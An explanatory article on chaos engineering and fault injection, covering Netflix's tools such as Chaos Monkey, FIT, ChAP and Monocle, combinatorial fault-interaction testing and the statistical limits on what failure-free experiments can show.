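# Chaos engineering and fault injection as ways to find unforeseen failure interactions

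## What chaos engineering is and the problem it answers

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing faults in a running computer system, within limits, to learn how the whole system responds. Companies that run large internet services developed it in the 2000s and 2010s, and Netflix named it. Engineers usually apply it to a distributed system, a set of programs on many computers that coordinate over a network. Each program, called a service, does one job, such as recommending films, and answers requests from other services, called its clients. Engineers prefer to experiment in production, the live system that serves real users, rather than on a test copy.

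Chaos engineering exists because engineers cannot reliably predict, from the design of each service, how all of them will behave together. Netflix runs everything except the video streams on computers it rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes two failures in this system.

### How working services fail together

In one example, an overloaded server takes longer and longer to answer. A client keeps its outgoing requests in its own memory, in a queue with no maximum length. If the client produces 100 requests a second and the server can now take only 80, the queue grows by 20 a second, or 72,000 an hour, until the client runs out of memory and crashes. The server whose slowness caused the crash may still be giving correct answers.

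The other example involves a cache, which stores copies of recent answers so that the service behind it does not have to produce them again. The service has a brief problem and returns an error, which the cache stores as if it were an ordinary answer. Every other client that makes the same request then gets the error from the cache, even if the service has since recovered.

Both are emergent failure interactions, which come from how parts affect one another and would not show up if each part were examined alone. Someone who reviews only the client sees a queue that stays short as long as the server is quick, while a review of only the server shows a program that slows down under heavy load, as most programs do. Both failures are easy to understand once they have happened, and an experienced engineer who looked at client and server together, with a slow server in mind, would probably spot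 the queue. "Emergent" here means only that nobody had looked at the combination. There are too many combinations to look at them all, since a system of 1,000 services has 499,500 pairs, before counting groups of three or the different ways each service can go wrong.

The standard vocabulary distinguishes what goes wrong in a component from what users experience. In *A Survey on Fault Injection Techniques*, Ziade, Ayoubi and Velazco (2004) define a fault as a defect in a hardware or software component, an error as the incorrect state that the fault produces, and a failure as not performing an action that is due. For an internet service, a crashed server or a lost message is a fault, and a failure occurs when users see the service stop doing what it should. Netflix's engineers often use "failure" for both faults and failures. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell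 include a case that matters for interactions, in which a system complies with its specification but still fails because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

Calls between services sometimes fail, so engineers build in defences. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, covers the most common ones. A timeout makes the client stop waiting after a fixed period, and a retry sends the request again. Netflix also relies on fallbacks, which serve something simpler when a service is unavailable. For example, the bookmark service stores where a viewer stopped watching, and if it does not respond, the film starts from the beginning.

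These defences help with an isolated fault, but they also shift load around the system. Clients that make up to three attempts can triple the traffic to a server that is slow because it is already overloaded. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that the resulting "retry storm" may continue until the full system fails. The usual remedy is backoff, which makes the client wait longer before each new attempt. Clients that failed at the same moment may still all retry together, so AWS recommends adding jitter, a random variation in the wait. Fallbacks also shift load. Basiri and colleagues describe a service that bypasses a broken cache and sends its requests straight to the service behind it. Users notice nothing in the short term, but the service behind the cache has to handle more requests.

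Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power try to find bad combinations in advance, largely on paper. A hazard analysis is a systematic attempt to list the ways a system could cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both depend on what their authors thought to include. Basiri and colleagues' doubts about written specifications apply to both methods, although they discuss neither. They argue that nobody can list every input that users and hardware will produce, and that at Netflix's scale it is impractical to combine the specifications of all the services and reason about the result. The system also keeps changing, because engineers release new code and alter settings hundreds of times a day. An internet company therefore cannot follow the computer scientist Jim Gray's 1985 advice to install proven hardware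 and software and then leave it alone.

### From the laboratory to live systems

Fault injection, which means causing a chosen fault to see what happens, is decades older than Netflix. In the 1970s engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched what the machine did. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes how laboratories could force voltages onto the pins of a chip, bombard it with heavy ions or use software to corrupt memory. One system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden held a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber. Radiation hit one processor while the other served as a reference, so a difference between them revealed an error.

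Some results from that period still apply. Researchers working with MARS, a fault-tolerant computer system from the Technical University of Vienna, compared radiation, electromagnetic interference and pin-level injection, and found that the three methods produced different types of error. What experimenters learn therefore depends on the fault model, the list of fault types they can inject. In tests with Ferrari, a tool from the University of Texas, many faults in system libraries and input-output routines went undetected because the workload seldom used those routines. Hsueh and colleagues also point out that fault injection does not measure availability or the average time between failures. It shows how a system responds to a fault but gives little information about how often the fault will occur.

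*Principles of Antifragile Software* (Monperrus, 2017) traces the idea of injecting faults into a live system to a 1975 proposal by Yau and Cheung to insert fake "ghost planes" into an air traffic control system. If every ghost plane landed safely while interacting with the system and its human operators, people would have good reason to trust the system. According to Monperrus, the idea then went almost unnoticed for about forty years, with very little academic work on it.

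Amazon and Google were running drills with deliberate failures before Netflix moved from its own data centre to the cloud. In *Chaos Engineering*, an IEEE Computer Society article with the same title as the Netflix paper, Cameron quotes Netflix engineers on what they learned from the move: the cloud consisted of many cheap machines, servers were more likely to disappear, and engineers had to scramble in the middle of the night to restore service. In response, they built Chaos Monkey, a program that picks production servers at random and shuts them down. John Ciancutti of Netflix described it in December 2010, in *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly*, as one of the first systems the company's engineers built in AWS, although some histories date it to 2011.

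Chaos Monkey runs during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix (2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to find out whether the spare has air in it and whether you remember how to fit it. Early versions made a random draw every hour, and the team behind a service could change the odds or opt out. The purpose was partly to change how people worked. Engineers who know that any server may shut down without warning will design for it, and Basiri and colleagues report that all engineers at Netflix came to do this routinely.

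Cameron's article also describes a small discovery. One server synchronised part of Netflix's DNS configuration (DNS translates names into network addresses), and somebody had patched that server by hand. Chaos Monkey shut it down. Amazon replaced it automatically, but the replacement lacked the manual settings, and an incident followed. Losing a server is the most ordinary fault in the cloud, and Netflix had planned for it, but had not foreseen what the automatic replacement would do. Netflix engineers told this story to win support for the practice, so it illustrates the kind of problem an experiment can find but is not evidence of how often experiments find one.

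Netflix soon wanted to simulate other faults. A dead server is fairly easy to replace, but a slow one is harder to detect. Latency Monkey imitated slow servers by adding delays to communication between services. Chaos Gorilla simulated the loss of an Amazon availability zone, a unit of one or more data centres. In 2011 much of this "Simian Army" was still an aspiration. A few years later Netflix was running monthly exercises that simulated the loss of an entire region, which contains several zones.

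Basiri and colleagues turned these tools into a discipline in an article first published in 2016. They defined it as "experimenting on a distributed system in order to build confidence" that the system can withstand turbulent conditions in production, such as a hardware fault, a surge of requests or a malformed value in the settings.

### How an experiment works

Basiri and colleagues set out four principles. Engineers should build each experiment around a hypothesis about the steady state, the normal range of some measure of the service's health. They should vary real-world events, such as the causes of past outages, because programmers tend to test the "happy path" where nothing goes wrong. They should run the experiment in production, since no test copy reproduces every aspect of the live system. They should also automate experiments to run continuously, because each change to the system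 makes earlier results less trustworthy.

A single experiment then has four steps:

1. Define the steady state as a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour.
2. Hypothesise that the steady state will continue in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a cut network connection.
4. Look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the hypothesis.

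In a hypothetical experiment on the bookmark service, engineers choose a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. They make every request to the service fail for the experimental group and change nothing for the control group. If both groups start videos at about the same rate, the fallback works and the engineers become more confident. If the experimental group starts videos at a lower rate, playback depends on a service that everyone thought was optional.

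Experimenters cannot cause some events themselves. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects users to other regions as though one had failed and observes the effects. Other events are too dangerous to cause for all users at once. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the discipline's online statement, last revised in March 2019, therefore lists minimising the blast radius as its fifth principle. The blast radius is the share of users or traffic that an experiment can harm. The principle allows some short-term harm to customers but makes the engineer responsible for containing it.

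The procedure depends on the choice of measure. Around 2008 Netflix staff tracked hundreds of metrics by hand, which could not continue as the service grew. Netflix's *SPS* (2015) explains how the company settled on one metric, stream starts per second, the number of users who start a video each second. It follows a regular daily cycle, peaking in the evening and bottoming out in the early morning, and it changes sharply when servers, devices or the user interface have problems.

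A fixed alarm threshold would not suit such a cycle, because a figure that is healthy at four in the morning would mean a serious failure at nine in the evening. For everyday monitoring, Netflix used double exponential smoothing, which keeps running estimates of the current level and its trend, giving the most weight to recent observations. The method raises an alert when the actual figure leaves the expected range. It caught drops well but gave false alarms for a while after a sharp recovery. A controlled experiment avoids most of this difficulty because engineers compare two groups of users over the same period.

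Basiri and colleagues do not build hypotheses on processor load, though it would also be easy to measure, because it does not directly show whether people can watch anything. Load may rise because a service is running in a degraded mode while viewers notice no change. Engineers still watch such internal figures during an experiment and may stop it early if they look wrong, even if stream starts hold steady. But counting stream starts can miss some failures. A film that starts at the wrong place still counts as a start, and a fault that corrupted billing records might not change the count at all.

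### What separates it from ordinary testing

An ordinary software test checks that a program turns a known input into the expected output. A chaos experiment has no list of correct outputs for the whole system, so the engineer chooses a fault and checks whether users can still complete their tasks. The useful result is often a system response that nobody had documented.

Traditional fault injection is closer to chaos engineering, and Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, see the main difference as where the faults are injected. Laboratory injection usually happens offline, where researchers can slow the machine down and inspect its processor's registers. In production they can do neither freely, and they must judge the outcome from whatever monitoring the live system has. But they can test the system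 at full size with real traffic, which may reveal defects that a smaller test copy would hide. The risks Zhang and colleagues list are corrupted data, a worse experience for users and financial loss.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the experiments reveal that analysis had missed. Basiri and colleagues offer principles and examples, but they do not count the weaknesses their experiments exposed or compare them with what a careful design review would have caught.

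It is unclear whether chaos engineering could also work for AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, and a multi-agent system joins several agents. These systems also consist of parts that pass work to one another, often with timeouts, retries and fallbacks, so there is reason to expect failures like those of the queue and the cache. But a language model can return a fluent wrong answer with no error signal, and it is not obvious what metric would replace stream starts per second.

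## What theory says an experiment can and cannot reveal

Engineers running a chaos experiment must first choose a fault to inject and a measure to watch. How much the experiment can reveal beyond what they already knew depends on what they failed to foresee. They may know that a server can crash but not what the crash will lead to, or understand two faults well but never have considered them together. They may also have overlooked a whole type of fault, or have no measure that would register the harm.

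### What engineers can fail to foresee

Fault injection is well suited to finding unforeseen consequences of a known fault, because the engineer can cause the fault and watch what happens without having to guess the consequence. This is what happened when Chaos Monkey shut down the hand-patched DNS server at Netflix. Testing single faults also takes few experiments, because there are not many more of them than there are services.

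Injecting two known faults together is only slightly harder than injecting one, but the experimenter has to know which two to inject. Most pairs do no more harm together than the two faults do separately, so the experimenter has to search for the exceptions.

A fault injection tool injects only the types of fault its programmers built it to inject, so it cannot deliberately test a type that nobody listed. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Hochstein, Jones and Tucker, 2019) describes a Netflix platform that checks how the live system handles components that fail or slow down. The platform would not show what happens when a service promptly returns a wrong answer. An experiment sometimes reveals an unlisted fault by luck, as in the DNS case, where an injected crash exposed a configuration fault. Otherwise, engineers have to think of new types of fault and add them to the fault model.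 In a book for practitioners, Basiri and colleagues say they want to explore surges in traffic, race conditions (where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first) and machines that give different answers to different observers.

Engineers can extend the list without relying on imagination by copying faults from the live system. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) does this for system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls and over 100 error codes, which makes at least 30,000 possible pairings, many of which never occur in practice. The paper's tool, Phoebe, records which calls fail naturally and then makes those failures more frequent, for example by raising an error's rate from one call in a million to one in a hundred. In trials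 with an email server and a file-downloading program, Phoebe recorded 84 million natural failures across 23 system calls, and the amplified errors exposed weaknesses in both programs. The method shows how software copes when a familiar error becomes common, but it does not test errors that never occurred while Phoebe was recording.

An experiment can appear to succeed when nobody measures the harm it causes. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues tested exception handlers in Java programs, the code that runs when an operation signals an error. They call a handler "silent" if it does not do what it should but shows users nothing unusual and logs nothing. The program carries on in the wrong internal state, which may cause another failure later. An experiment that checked only whether users received the right page could count a silent handler as a success. The researchers' tool triggered errors in 339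 handlers across three open-source applications. It found 18 that fully preserved normal behaviour and 34 so weak that developers would struggle to trace a later failure back to them.

### Counting the combinations

In a talk about failure testing at Netflix, Alvaro and Andrus give the example of a process that involves about 100 services. If each service either works or does not, there are C(100, *k*) ways to choose *k* of them to break. If each can fail in *m* ways, the number is C(100, *k*) × *m*^*k*. The table shows these numbers for one fault type and for three (say, a crash, a delay and a wrong answer). It also shows how long the one-type experiments would take if run one after another at ten minutes each.

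| Services broken at once | One fault type | Three fault types | Time needed, one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 44,550 | 34 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 4,365,900 | 3 years |
| Any number | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 2.4 × 10^25 years |

Timing adds more cases, because a service that survives two faults an hour apart may fail if the second comes a minute after the first, while the service is still recovering. If engineers test each pair in both orders and with ten different gaps between the faults, the 44,550 pairs become 891,000 experiments, which would take about 17 years.

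These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because many services never take part in the same request. A request that uses only ten services involves 45 pairs and 120 triples, which engineers could test in about a day. But different requests use different services, and services that never call each other may still share a database or a network link.

Choosing at random is a poor way to search for something rare. If exactly one of the 4,950 pairs is harmful, 300 randomly chosen pairs have a 6 percent chance of including it. Choosing by judgement is better but reintroduces the engineers' blind spots. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, listed experimental design "limited by our heuristics" among the problems of the automated system. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, argue that ordinary users need tools that select the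 faults for them. Lineage-driven fault injection does this by working backwards from a successful request to the faults that could have made it fail.

### How many factors a failure needs

The size of the search would matter less if nearly all harmful combinations involved only a few conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for this pattern in recorded software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, count the conditions that must hold together to trigger a failure. The count is two for a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a recorded medical device failure that occurred when the altitude adjustment was at zero metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres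 a minute.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA was developing to manage scientific data. A single condition triggered 67 percent of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93 percent, and three or fewer triggered 98 percent. In an earlier study of 15 years of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97 percent of the flaws whose reports gave enough detail, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a study of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, no failure needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors, though this is not guaranteed to find every defect.

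The rule is useful because a single test can cover many combinations. A program with 20 settings of ten values each has 10^20 possible configurations. The settings form 4,845 groups of four, and each group has 10,000 combinations of values, so there are 48,450,000 combinations to cover. But every test gives a value to all 20 settings and therefore covers 4,845 combinations, one from each group. In the ideal case 10,000 tests would be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would do in practice.

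This saving does not carry over to live systems, even if the rule does. In theory, ten tests can cover every pair among 100 services. Engineers leave every service working in one test, then break each service in five of the other nine, choosing a different set of five for each service. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of services is broken together at least once. But each of those nine tests would break about 55 services on average. The whole product would stop working, and nobody could tell which pair was responsible. Experimenters who want an interpretable result and a small blast radius have to inject one or two faults at a time, which takes thousands of experiments.

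The rule itself may also hold less well for live services. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and failures with complicated causes are probably harder to write up. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of the six studies used errors that researchers had planted. The 2004 paper warns that the approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, as most distributed systems do. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80 percent of some classes of bug but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces.

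*The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) examines Mandelbugs, the bugs that are hardest to reproduce. These depend partly on indirect factors, which are conditions outside the program's direct inputs, such as the timing of events or the state of the machine. The paper suggests that Mandelbugs involve more factors than simple bugs. Combinatorial testing can still find them, but only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

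An experiment can expose a failure by injecting fewer faults than the failure has causes, if the live system already supplies the rest. The client with the endless queue crashes only if the server is slow, traffic is heavy and the slowness lasts long enough. When traffic is already heavy, a single injected delay that lasts long enough meets the other two conditions and triggers the crash. When traffic is light, the same experiment would not reveal the problem.

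A failure that depends on only a few factors can still be unforeseen. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a numerical conversion failed, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that a single operating condition triggered it, a horizontal velocity greater than that of Ariane 4. The NIST studies are therefore a good reason to begin with single faults and pairs, but a much weaker reason to test nothing else.

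### What a clean record shows

Suppose engineers repeat an experiment *n* times and the service never fails. If each trial is independent and has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication, provided that *n* was above 30. After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still compatible with the evidence.

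A ten-minute experiment may affect a million requests, but they all share the same software, traffic and cache state. They are therefore closer to one trial than to a million as evidence about how the system responds to the fault.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. If engineers test 300 of the 161,700 triples, chosen at random, and find no harm, up to 1 percent of all triples, or about 1,600, may still be harmful. If they chose the 300 by judgement, the formula gives no bound on the rest. In either case, a finding of no harm covers only the kinds of harm they measured. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

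Rare failures are a harder problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight control, whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing a single copy until it failed would take that long on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would still take 114 years.

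Designers try to get round this with redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version has a 10^−5 chance of failing in an hour and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10^10 hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli suppose that the true rate of joint failures is 10^−7 an hour, a thousand times higher than if the versions were independent. A test lasting 100 years would then have a better than 90 percent chance of showing no joint failure, in which case the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

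Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. There is often even less reason to expect servers in an internet service to fail independently, because the spares usually run identical software. Butler and Finelli conclude that an experiment can show that a model of how faults interact is wrong, but not that it is right for very reliable systems, and this limit applies directly to chaos engineering.

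Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different argument. Under their assumptions, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it a one-half chance of running for another *t* hours. To expect a billion hours of operation, the observer must either watch for a billion hours or already have strong reasons for confidence. Even a system with a long good record can fail. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

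Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the question some 20 years after they first wrote on it. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment would recognise a wrong result. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still finds that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

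Fault injection avoids part of this difficulty because engineers do not have to wait for the fault. Suppose a cloud region fails once every two years and a company simulates the loss 60 times without trouble. The chance that a regional loss brings down the service is at most about 5 percent, so this cause should produce a failure no more than once in 40 years. That may be good enough for a streaming company. But the total failure rate is a sum over all causes, each with its own frequency and its own chance of doing harm. The experiments do not measure the frequencies, and an estimate based on them leaves out any cause that is not in the fault model.

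### Live system or copy

The theory also helps explain why engineers accept the risk of experimenting in production. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Basiri and colleagues point out that in a copy of production, simulated clients do not behave like real ones and the DNS configuration may not match. The indirect factors behind Mandelbugs are another reason to experiment in production, because a live system contains many conditions that nobody would think to reproduce. An experiment there includes those conditions without anyone having to list them.

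The objections concern harm, noise and repeatability, and these problems make one another worse. Engineers limit harm by exposing few users, but this makes small effects hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose 2 percent of attempts to start a film normally fail. An experiment needs about 14,000 attempts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 2.5 percent at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a rise to 2.1 percent takes over 300,000 in each group.

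A small experiment can also miss failures that depend on load. Suppose a cache answers 90 percent of requests and passes the rest to the service behind it. If the cache breaks for everyone, that service receives ten times its normal traffic and may collapse. But if engineers break the cache for 1 percent of users, the service's load rises by only 9 percent, and the experiment misses the problem. Some overloads, called metastable failures, continue after their original cause is gone, so engineers who run a larger experiment may not be able to stop the overload by removing the fault.

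Experiments on a live system are hard to repeat because nobody can restore its exact traffic and internal state. A failure that appears only once may be a rare interaction or a coincidence. In a copy of the system, engineers can replay the sequence. The safeguards also create problems. Hochstein observed that "safety adds complexity" and showed an error that Netflix's fault injection code had produced. That code was in a library shared by every application, so a bug in it could have affected many of them.

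It seems sensible to use a copy of the system for dangerous faults and for searches that need many repetitions, and to test in production only what the copy leaves out. The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A viewer whose film doesn't start can try again, but some harms are irreversible, even if they affect few people.

### How results go out of date

An experiment tests the system as it is on the day it runs, and even tiny risks from later changes add up. If, for example, a system undergoes 200 changes a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of invalidating a particular result, that result has a 55 percent chance of still being true after a month.

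Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit on how much worse the new one may be. For a safety-critical system, they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Engineers who fix a weakness found by an experiment therefore have to repeat that experiment and, strictly speaking, some of the others.

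Constant change also undermines the 3/*n* bound, which assumes that all *n* trials tested the same system. At Netflix's monthly rate, the 60 simulated regional losses would take five years, and by then the system would have little in common with the one first tested. Automation helps most when there are few different experiments to run. At ten minutes each, a company could repeat all 100 single-service experiments every day, but one pass through the 4,950 pairs would take 34 days. At 200 changes a day, engineers would make nearly 7,000 changes to the system in that time.

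## Automated experiments at Netflix and Uber

Netflix and Uber have built platforms that run fault injection experiments automatically and repeat them as their systems change. Netflix injects faults into the requests of a small share of its customers, while Uber uses only test accounts. Engineers at both companies have described the weaknesses they found and some that their method could not find.

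### From Latency Monkey to single requests

Latency Monkey, Netflix's early tool for imitating slow services, delayed a server's responses or replaced them with errors. A long enough delay could imitate the loss of a whole service without shutting it down. But the delay affected every application that called the server, whether or not its owners wanted to take part. *FIT* (Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus, 2014) explains that its authors could not predict where failures would appear, and that customers suffered if timeouts or fallbacks did not work. Hochstein calls the tool "too dangerous", and developers became wary of it.

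Its replacement, Failure Injection Testing (FIT), injects faults into chosen requests. Every request from a viewer's device enters Netflix through a gateway called Zuul. If a request is part of the experiment, for example because it comes from a particular account, Zuul attaches an instruction to it. Each service passes the instruction on with any further calls it makes. Libraries shared by Netflix's applications check for the instruction at fixed injection points, such as just before a call to another service, a cache or a database. At the point named in the instruction, the code waits or returns an error instead of making the call. The service it would have called is unaffected, and requests outside the experiment get normal answers.

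Andrus and colleagues usually begin with a single test account or device. If that goes well, they move to a small percentage of production requests and gradually increase it to 100 percent. One device is enough to show whether a fallback exists and whether the app can display it, but some problems appear only when many calls fail, so engineers also needed larger tests. Jones, in *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, recalls engineers starting an experiment, hoping it would go well, and watching the graphs together in a war room.

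### The bookmarks experiment step by step

Netflix then built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which uses FIT to inject faults and adds a control group. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017), in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, describe an early version, and Hochstein and colleagues describe a more mature one. The latter use the bookmark service as their example. A service named API calls the bookmark service on viewers' behalf, and the example assumes that API runs on 180 servers. The experiment proceeds as follows:

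1. An engineer chooses the fault (every call from API to the bookmark service fails) and the size of the experiment (1 percent of users).
2. ChAP creates two small copies of the API cluster with the same software and settings. One percent of 180 servers rounds up to two, so each copy has two servers. The copies have new network names and therefore receive no traffic at first.
3. ChAP starts a monitoring job that reports successful and failed video starts every second. Netflix's main monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is too slow for stopping a harmful experiment.
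4. Zuul randomly assigns 1 percent of active users to the experimental group and another 1 percent to the control group, and routes each group to its own copy of API. Requests from the experimental group also carry the instruction to fail calls to the bookmark service.
5. ChAP compares stream starts in the two groups, as counted by both servers and devices, and stops the experiment early if customers are suffering too much. A dashboard also shows the response times, errors and processor load of the two clusters.
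6. At the end, ChAP stops the fault injection and removes the extra servers. A statistical program checks whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

The control group has its own new servers so that the fault is the only difference between the two groups. If engineers compared the experimental group with the main cluster, they could not separate the effect of the fault from the effect of running on two newly started servers.

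The small clusters also solve part of the load problem described in the previous section. Two servers handling 1 percent of users carry about the normal load per server, and all their calls to the bookmark service fail, as they would in a complete outage. If this overwhelms API, the experiment will show it, even though 99 percent of users are unaffected. Haley Tucker, one of ChAP's engineers, says on *Break Things on Purpose*, a podcast from Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools, that Netflix is almost always serving a fallback to someone somewhere. But a fallback that works for an occasional request may cause trouble when every request needs it.

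Services further along the chain don't get a realistic load. Basiri and colleagues give an example in which service A calls B and B calls C. When C becomes overloaded and returns errors, B's fallback fails, so B returns errors too. A then calls C directly as its own fallback, which increases the load on C and causes an outage. Basiri and colleagues hoped ChAP would catch failures like this one, but in their sample experiment only 0.15 percent of requests go to the experimental group. An experiment of that size could expose B's broken fallback, because ChAP counts failed fallbacks, but the extra calls would hardly add to C's load.

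Users stay in the same group throughout an experiment, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. Tucker explains in *A Sticky Situation* that this is mainly because of retries. If ChAP assigned each request separately, a failed request would probably succeed when the device tried again, and the problem would be harder to see. Keeping users in one group makes errors more visible but also harms those users more, which is one reason for the safety limits.

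### Safety limits

Like Chaos Monkey, ChAP runs only in working hours, on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. ChAP runs no experiments during a failover, when Netflix moves traffic from a troubled region to the other two, because each region then receives an unusual number of requests. According to the Gremlin interview, ChAP also stops any experiment in progress when a failover begins, and anyone in the company can press a button that stops all experiments. ChAP does not repeat a failed experiment until someone has marked the problem as resolved.

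The automatic stop works quickly when the harm is large. Tucker describes two experiments that ChAP stopped, one after about two and a half minutes and the other after about one minute. The stop uses a cruder test than the final analysis, and Hochstein and colleagues had to raise its error threshold substantially because a single faulty device repeating the same error can otherwise make a healthy experiment look harmful.

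These limits also prevent engineers from testing the evening peak for viewers in their own time zone, which comes after office hours, and the unusual load that a failover puts on the remaining regions. They leave less time for experiments, too. An eight-hour day has room for ten 45-minute experiments in a row. Even with five running at once, each affecting 1 percent of traffic, one region would have room for 50 a day, and testing all 4,950 pairs among 100 services would take 99 working days.

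### How Monocle chooses experiments

At first, ChAP's developers expected other teams to design their own experiments. Few teams did so regularly, even after the developers offered to help. Jones recalls that designing a single experiment took long meetings because nobody could keep all the relevant timeouts, retries and dependencies in mind. So the developers built Monocle, a service that collects this information and generates experiments from it.

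Monocle deals with two kinds of dependency. A client is the code that calls another service, and a Hystrix command is a wrapper around such calls that adds a timeout and, usually, a fallback. For each dependency, Monocle can generate three experiments: make the call fail, delay it to just under the timeout, or delay it to just over. If calls time out after 1,000 milliseconds and 99 percent of them normally finish within 100, a delay of roughly 900 milliseconds brings a slow call close to the limit.

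Two scores determine what runs first:

- Criticality = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × connections
- Priority = criticality × safety × experiment weight

The type value is 100 for a Hystrix command and 1 for a client, because the developers wanted to check fallbacks first. Traffic is 0 if less than 0.1 percent of incoming requests use the dependency, 10 if less than 1 percent do, 100 if less than 10 percent do and 1,000 otherwise. Connections is the number of clients inside a command, or the number of commands around a client. Safety is +1 if Monocle classifies the experiment as safe and −1 otherwise. The weight is 3 for a failed call, 2 for a delay just under the timeout and 1 for a delay just over it.

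For example, suppose that 40 percent of requests use a command that contains one client and allows one retry. Its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. If the experiment is safe, failing the call has a priority of 600,000, and the two delays have priorities of 400,000 and 200,000. If only 5 percent of requests used the command, the priority of failing the call would fall to 60,000. If fewer than 0.1 percent did, the priority would be zero, and Monocle would never run the experiment, because it runs only those with positive scores.

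Hochstein and colleagues do not report whether experiments with high scores found more weaknesses. The safety score has a particularly strong effect on what Monocle can find. Monocle treats a command as unsafe to fail if it has no fallback or if engineers already know that it affects stream starts, login or signup. It also checks that the fallback has worked recently. It therefore tests only where the available evidence suggests that nothing will go wrong, so a real failure is nearly always a surprise. But it leaves out rarely used code, which ordinary traffic also tests least.

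### What Netflix found

Monocle's experiments revealed several timeouts that engineers had set incorrectly and several services that were more important to the business than their owners had thought. Jones describes one such service, whose team ran the experiment itself. The team believed the service was non-critical because it had a fallback, but the fallback seldom ran and did not work. The team fixed the fallback before it could cause an outage. Another team had been seeing an intermittent problem with signups at night during certain releases. The team reproduced the problem by adding a 500-millisecond delay and found the cause in the logs.

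The clearest interaction was between a timeout and a thread pool. By default, a Hystrix command has ten threads, each of which handles one call at a time. If each call takes 100 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 100 calls a second. If each takes a second, they can handle only ten, so at 50 calls a second, 40 would have no free thread. In the experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds to the calls inside one command. The threads filled up, and the command rejected further calls and served the fallback. For a while it served only fallbacks, without trying the service at all.

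Neither setting was a mistake in itself. A long timeout does little harm if there are plenty of threads, and ten threads are enough if calls are quick. Together, the two settings allowed a slow but working service to become unavailable. According to Netflix's records, the timeout was much longer than 99 percent of calls needed, so the remedy was to shorten it so that slow calls would release their threads sooner.

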